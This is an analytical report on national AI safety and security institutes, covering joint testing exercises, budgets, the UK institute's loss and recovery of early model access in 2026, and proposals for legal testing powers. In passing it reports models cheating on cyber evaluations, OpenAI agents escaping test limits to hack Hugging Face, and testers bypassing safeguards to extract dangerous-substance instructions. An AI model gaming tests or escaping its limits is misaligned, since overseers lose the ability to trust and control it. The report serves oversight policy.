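The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets small institutes take part in tests they could not easily run alone. The UK now coordinates the network. Members had completed at least three joint exercises by their July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where they released reports on the second and third.

The second exercise covered testing in different languages. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three aims for the exercises that Australia joined: improving how countries test general-purpose models, checking how AI works across languages, and assessing the risks of data leaks, fraud and cyber threats from agents. These aims probably correspond, in order, to the first, second and third exercises. Singapore's institute hosts full reports on the second and third, which suggests that it led or coordinated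 much of the work. It also supplied Moonshot, the free software for the multilingual agent tests, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name.

Members ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods. The second report's title begins "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations", and the network has since turned to guidance on good practice. The exercises are therefore a weak basis for judging how dangerous any one model is, but better evidence of whether testers in different countries can carry out the same evaluation and agree on what counts as a failure.

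Australia gained most clearly from joint testing. Its researchers contributed to joint tests before it had an institute, so the new institute could start with people who had already worked with foreign testers. Japan's institute gained practical experience from a related event, Singapore's red-teaming challenge. It brought Japanese security companies to the challenge in January 2026, which spread the skills beyond its own small staff.

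The subjects are those that ten governments can easily discuss in public. Biological weapons are not on Australia's list. Few members have the experts to test for them, and governments are unlikely to share detailed results with so many others. The most demanding published joint test, of Kimi K3 on a British cyber range, involved only the UK and the United States. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that members are exploring more technical cooperation in pairs. Pairs can share sensitive material more easily, but if the best work moves to pairs, countries without a close partner will gain less from the network.

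### The domains almost nobody else covers

Weapons testing is the largest gap outside the UK and the United States. The EU has paid for such tests, but the other five institutes describe none. The EU contract is also the only public commitment to nuclear and radiological testing among all the institutes compared here.

Officials talk about loss of control more than their institutes test for it. Kim, the South Korean director, has named self-replication and superintelligence among the risks, and Charlton described misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) as the most important risk on the horizon. Australia has a project with CSIRO to find ways to supervise such systems, and the EU has a contract for tests. No institute outside the UK is known to have published its own test of whether a model would act against its operators.

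Small institutes cover cyberattack only lightly. The joint exercise included the cyber threats that agents pose, and Japan has published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems. None of the six is known to run its own cyber range. Cost is probably the main reason. One set of company ranges cost the UK about £1 million, more than a quarter of the Australian institute's yearly budget.

Canada and Singapore could afford to run experiments on persuasion, so other priorities must explain why they haven't. The participants in UK AISI's persuasion study of 76,000 people probably earned about £230,000 in total, or roughly 4% of the Canadian institute's yearly budget. A smaller study would cost less and would be especially useful in countries whose languages the British researchers didn't test.

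### Relying on other countries' tests

A model's ability to hack a computer or design an experiment is the same in every country, so Canada learns little by paying to repeat a measurement UK AISI has already made. Ten institutes could share a £1 million cyber range for £100,000 each. UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada give it access to their testing methods and intelligence on advanced AI.

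A British test won't show whether a model's safeguards fail in Malay or whether it gives bad advice about Canadian health services. Small institutes that specialise in such local questions and rely on the UK for weapons and hacking tests would together test more than if each built the same small set of tests.

Institutes that reuse one another's results can inherit the same mistakes. If nine other institutes had repeated UK AISI's first cyber scores, nobody else would have been able to notice that models had cheated. The British and American institutes reached similar estimates for GLM-5.2 using different tasks, which is stronger evidence than ten countries quoting one result. They could do this because each was able to build or choose its own tests.

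Shared tests also become less useful as more people hold copies, because the questions are more likely to end up in a developer's training data. If the owner keeps the test private, as the EU plans to do, other institutes have to trust the owner's results. They may not even see those results, since neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes everything it finds.

An institute can check another's result at low cost by repeating part of the test. Suppose UK AISI reports that a model solved 60% of a large set of tasks, and Australia reruns a random 50 of them. Australia's score would normally fall within 14 percentage points of the British one, so a result of 35% would show that something was wrong with the set-up or the original score. The rerun would not catch an error of five points, or a flaw in the tasks, because both institutes would be using the same ones. Even this check needs a few engineers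 and the cooperation of the institute that owns the test. For a closed model, the developer must also give the second institute the same access as the first.

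## When do model access and mandate matter more than money?

Access matters more than money when a developer or its government keeps a model from testers, and mandate matters more when ministers tell an institute to leave a subject alone. In September 2026 UK AISI, the best-funded of the national institutes, lost early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because the White House had asked the companies to withhold them. It regained access in October after British lobbying. In 2025 the British and American governments both narrowed what their institutes should test, apparently without cutting funding to do so.

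### How UK AISI lost early access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Developers share their models voluntarily, which worked well for the institute for a long time. After its tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, as a government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June.

By then the US government had begun to control who could use these models. A peer told the Lords that Washington had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen. The minister replied that both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Commerce Department was worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Access later returned, but Constantin (2026)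 reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. UK AISI didn't receive it, and Jones calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week.

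On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering these three models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage CAISI, heads that office.

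### The American reasons and the British reply

The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the United States had followed the same policy with every new frontier model.

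The security reason makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives its first users a head start, and US agencies would want to repair their own systems before anyone else could look for weaknesses in them. But UK AISI works for an allied government and does most of its hacking tests on simulated networks. Its testing would endanger American systems only if a model or a finding about one leaked, or if a test got out of control.

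The claim of a standing policy is harder to judge. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their public release or without one. These tests fit such a policy only if US agencies had finished their own first each time, which is possible.

Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to Mythos 5.1, which suggests it was following American wishes. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order, while most reports describe a request. The difference is small for Anthropic, since the U.S. government had cut off its products with 90 minutes' notice three months earlier.

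In Parliament on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld Anthropic model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, then turned to how it could keep people safer. The Cabinet Office said that Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report). Despite that funding, the institute had not had access to the Anthropic model, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

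On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also drawing on The Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and says the decision covers Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

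Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. For Anthropic it lasted at least five weeks, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. The practical loss was probably smaller. UK AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until about 1 October because of the July incident, so it couldn't have run its hardest hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of those weeks.

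### What the institute can test without early access

UK AISI's first published results came from April 2024 tests of models that anyone could use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. How much testing it could do without a developer's help depends on how the developer released the model.

| Release | Example | What UK AISI can test without help | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | GLM-5.2 | Every domain, with safeguards removed | Warning before release |
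| Closed, on public sale | Claude Opus 5.5 | Question sets, attacks on safeguards, persuasion studies, cyber ranges with safeguards on | Warning before release, and scores with safeguards off |
| Closed, for chosen users only | Mythos 5.1 | Nothing | Everything |

If a model is on public sale, UK AISI's red team can partly make up for missing access by bypassing its safeguards. This takes hours of expert time for each model, and the developer could close the testers' accounts.

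Money doesn't help an institute test a restricted model like Mythos 5.1. Developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so governments lose access to the ones they most want to test. UK AISI could still estimate a restricted model's abilities later, from open-weight models that catch up with it, but in hacking the lag is now four to seven months, so the estimate would come too late to serve as a warning.

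The AI Security Institute can also do work that doesn't depend on new models. In 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and released more of the software behind its evaluations, according to its list of posts.

Early access is valuable because a developer can fix problems before release, but an institute that has both money and access can still fail to change a company's decision. Narayan told Parliament that the institute's findings had led to changes before deployment. In the Lords debate, however, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, including how to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the tests and did not dispute the rest.

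### Access in December, and the letter to the prime minister

Cooperation with OpenAI had resumed by 1 December, when UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards off, a version that only OpenAI could supply. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because the published results on the institute's hardest cyber range covered no Anthropic model, though that could be a matter of timing.

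On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

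The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article, a Reuters story, attributes to the letter the claim that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, Burnham says this himself after he finishes quoting, so the institute's position was probably more cautious than the headlines.

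UK AISI's budget does little to help it measure the risk in the letter. Companies use unreleased AI models internally to build new ones. A tester who receives a finished model learns what it can do but little about how much another model contributed to building it. To find out, UK AISI would need access to the companies' research records and staff, which no increase in its own spending would provide.

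Burnham's proposed principles for an international agreement include independent checks by experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Embedded experts could face the same limits on publication.

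For now the government is asking companies to cooperate and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The same announcement mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no breakdown. If a tenth went to UK AISI, the £50 million would be about three quarters of its annual budget. That would pay for better tests, but it wouldn't have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

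### Domains that ministers removed

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. Simple tests for bias are among the cheapest to run, so cost can't have been the reason. A tester can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its recommendations. At the $15 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.1, reading 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token applications would cost about $300.

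The institute's founding remit was broad. The UK government's 2023 *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power and undermine trust in society, and that some of these risks were already harming people. But the results from spring 2024 covered four domains, and bias wasn't one of them. So the renaming probably closed off work on bias that the institute might have developed, more than it ended a large programme.

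Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an institute was limited by its mandate or by its access to models. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister had already told MPs that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use, and that a new law gave the government power to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. On that view, regulators were responsible for dealing with the harm, not the institute. The institute may also never have had access to that version of Grok. Either way, with £66 million a year, it could have afforded to test whether an image generator would produce indecent images.

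In the United States, Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and directed it towards national security and foreign models. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million, but its published assessments shifted from an American model to Chinese ones, and it added a test for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

This is better evidence for the effect of mandate than any comparison between countries, because the budget hardly changed. The effect is still hard to isolate, because CAISI also received its loan, lost staff and changed directors in the same period, and the rapid improvement of Chinese models would have attracted attention under any mandate. The White House's June 2026 restriction on publishing is a second case of a political decision changing what the public could see without changing the centre's funding.

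A broad mandate doesn't guarantee tests either. The EU's AI Office has a law to enforce but no known published test results, and Australia has assigned its new institute to test for a regulator without announcing more money. Both will need people who can run and interpret tests before their mandates matter much.

### Testing that the public can't see

Governments sometimes decline to say which models they are testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested.

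The public record is least reliable on weapons testing, in which intelligence agencies have a strong interest. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has described hostile actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Both UK AISI and CAISI have partners elsewhere in government with classified expertise.

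Contracts provide a partial check on what the institutes test, since governments often publish what they buy even when they keep the results secret. Biology contracts show that UK AISI and CAISI both do more than they publish. No public contract shows British testing of models for nuclear risks, but a government weapons laboratory could do that work without one.

The gap in weapons testing between the UK and the smaller institutes is probably wider than the published figures show, because the smaller institutes have few visible partners with classified expertise. The gap between the UK and the United States is probably narrower than it looks, because CAISI's $10 million covers only one office, and the Energy Department and the NSA can test models with their own money. Comparing the budgets of UK AISI and CAISI is therefore a better guide to the two governments' coverage of risks such as persuasion,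 which can be tested without classified information, than to their coverage of weapons risks.

Security clearance is another limit that money can't quickly remove, because a higher salary doesn't shorten the years of residence that vetting requires.

### Does money earn access?

Access and money may be more closely linked than the events of September suggest. Money pays for skilled testers, who find problems that developers want to fix. When a peer pressed the minister on AI risks in June, she replied that UK AISI is "very well respected by developers" and added, "That is why it has early access." Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and call its technical staff its most critical asset. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent.

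Events before September fit this explanation. In April the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview also had the most money and testers. Developers also use government testers' findings, as OpenAI did when CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

But ministers have a reason to credit the institute they fund, and Britain had other advantages. It started early, it is a close intelligence partner of the United States, and Sunak had met the heads of the three leading companies before the institute existed. CAISI, which has about an eighth of the money but the advantage of belonging to the developers' own government, has tested Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous requests.

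The events of September are the best test of the minister's claim, because UK AISI's access changed while its money and skill did not. Neither company gave a reason related to the quality of the institute's work, and a minister's lobbying restored access. The institute's skill may still have helped him, because CAISI uses British testing software and a British cyber range, so the Americans would also have lost something if cooperation had broken down.

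Money and talent seem to make developers willing to share their models, but the US government decides whether they may. A larger British budget would help persuade developers but do little to change White House decisions. Britain also has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, worth almost 17 times UK AISI's annual budget, but eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* points out that computing capacity doesn't guarantee access to the leading models. In July the Commons science committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology.

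For small institutes, a few well-connected people may matter more than the budget. Australia's institute, which hired from UK AISI and Google DeepMind, already has agreements with some developers.

### Proposals to change the arrangement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want UK AISI to depend less on testing models before release. They propose that it help build a British assurance industry of firms that check AI systems for the organisations that use them. UK AISI could develop Inspect, its free evaluation software, into the industry standard and help write requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service, UKAS, could then certify firms that meet those requirements. They also suggest research on how to verify what AI developers are doing and trace the actions of AI agents.

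This would use skills the institute already has and would survive another American ban. It would also need a wider mandate from ministers and might overload the institute's staff, a danger Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge. Certified firms could check a product that a hospital wants to buy, but they wouldn't see unreleased models unless developers let them. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose who does.

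Other proposals would give the state legal power over access to models. Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of this power and of the power to halt a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make UK AISI the regulator.

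The government hasn't accepted either idea. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan prepared a speech for 12 October arguing that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. But the legal changes Butcher describes would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, and wouldn't give UK AISI a right to test models.

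Such a right would also have limits. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the practical way to enforce it would be to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering in Britain. A developer facing a conflict between a British law and an American request might also delay its British release.

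Legal powers could also make developers less open. Developers may show UK AISI their weaknesses partly because it can't fine them or block a product. The separate regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute would protect that openness better than ControlAI's plan, but only if the regulator didn't use the testers' findings as evidence against the companies that had cooperated.
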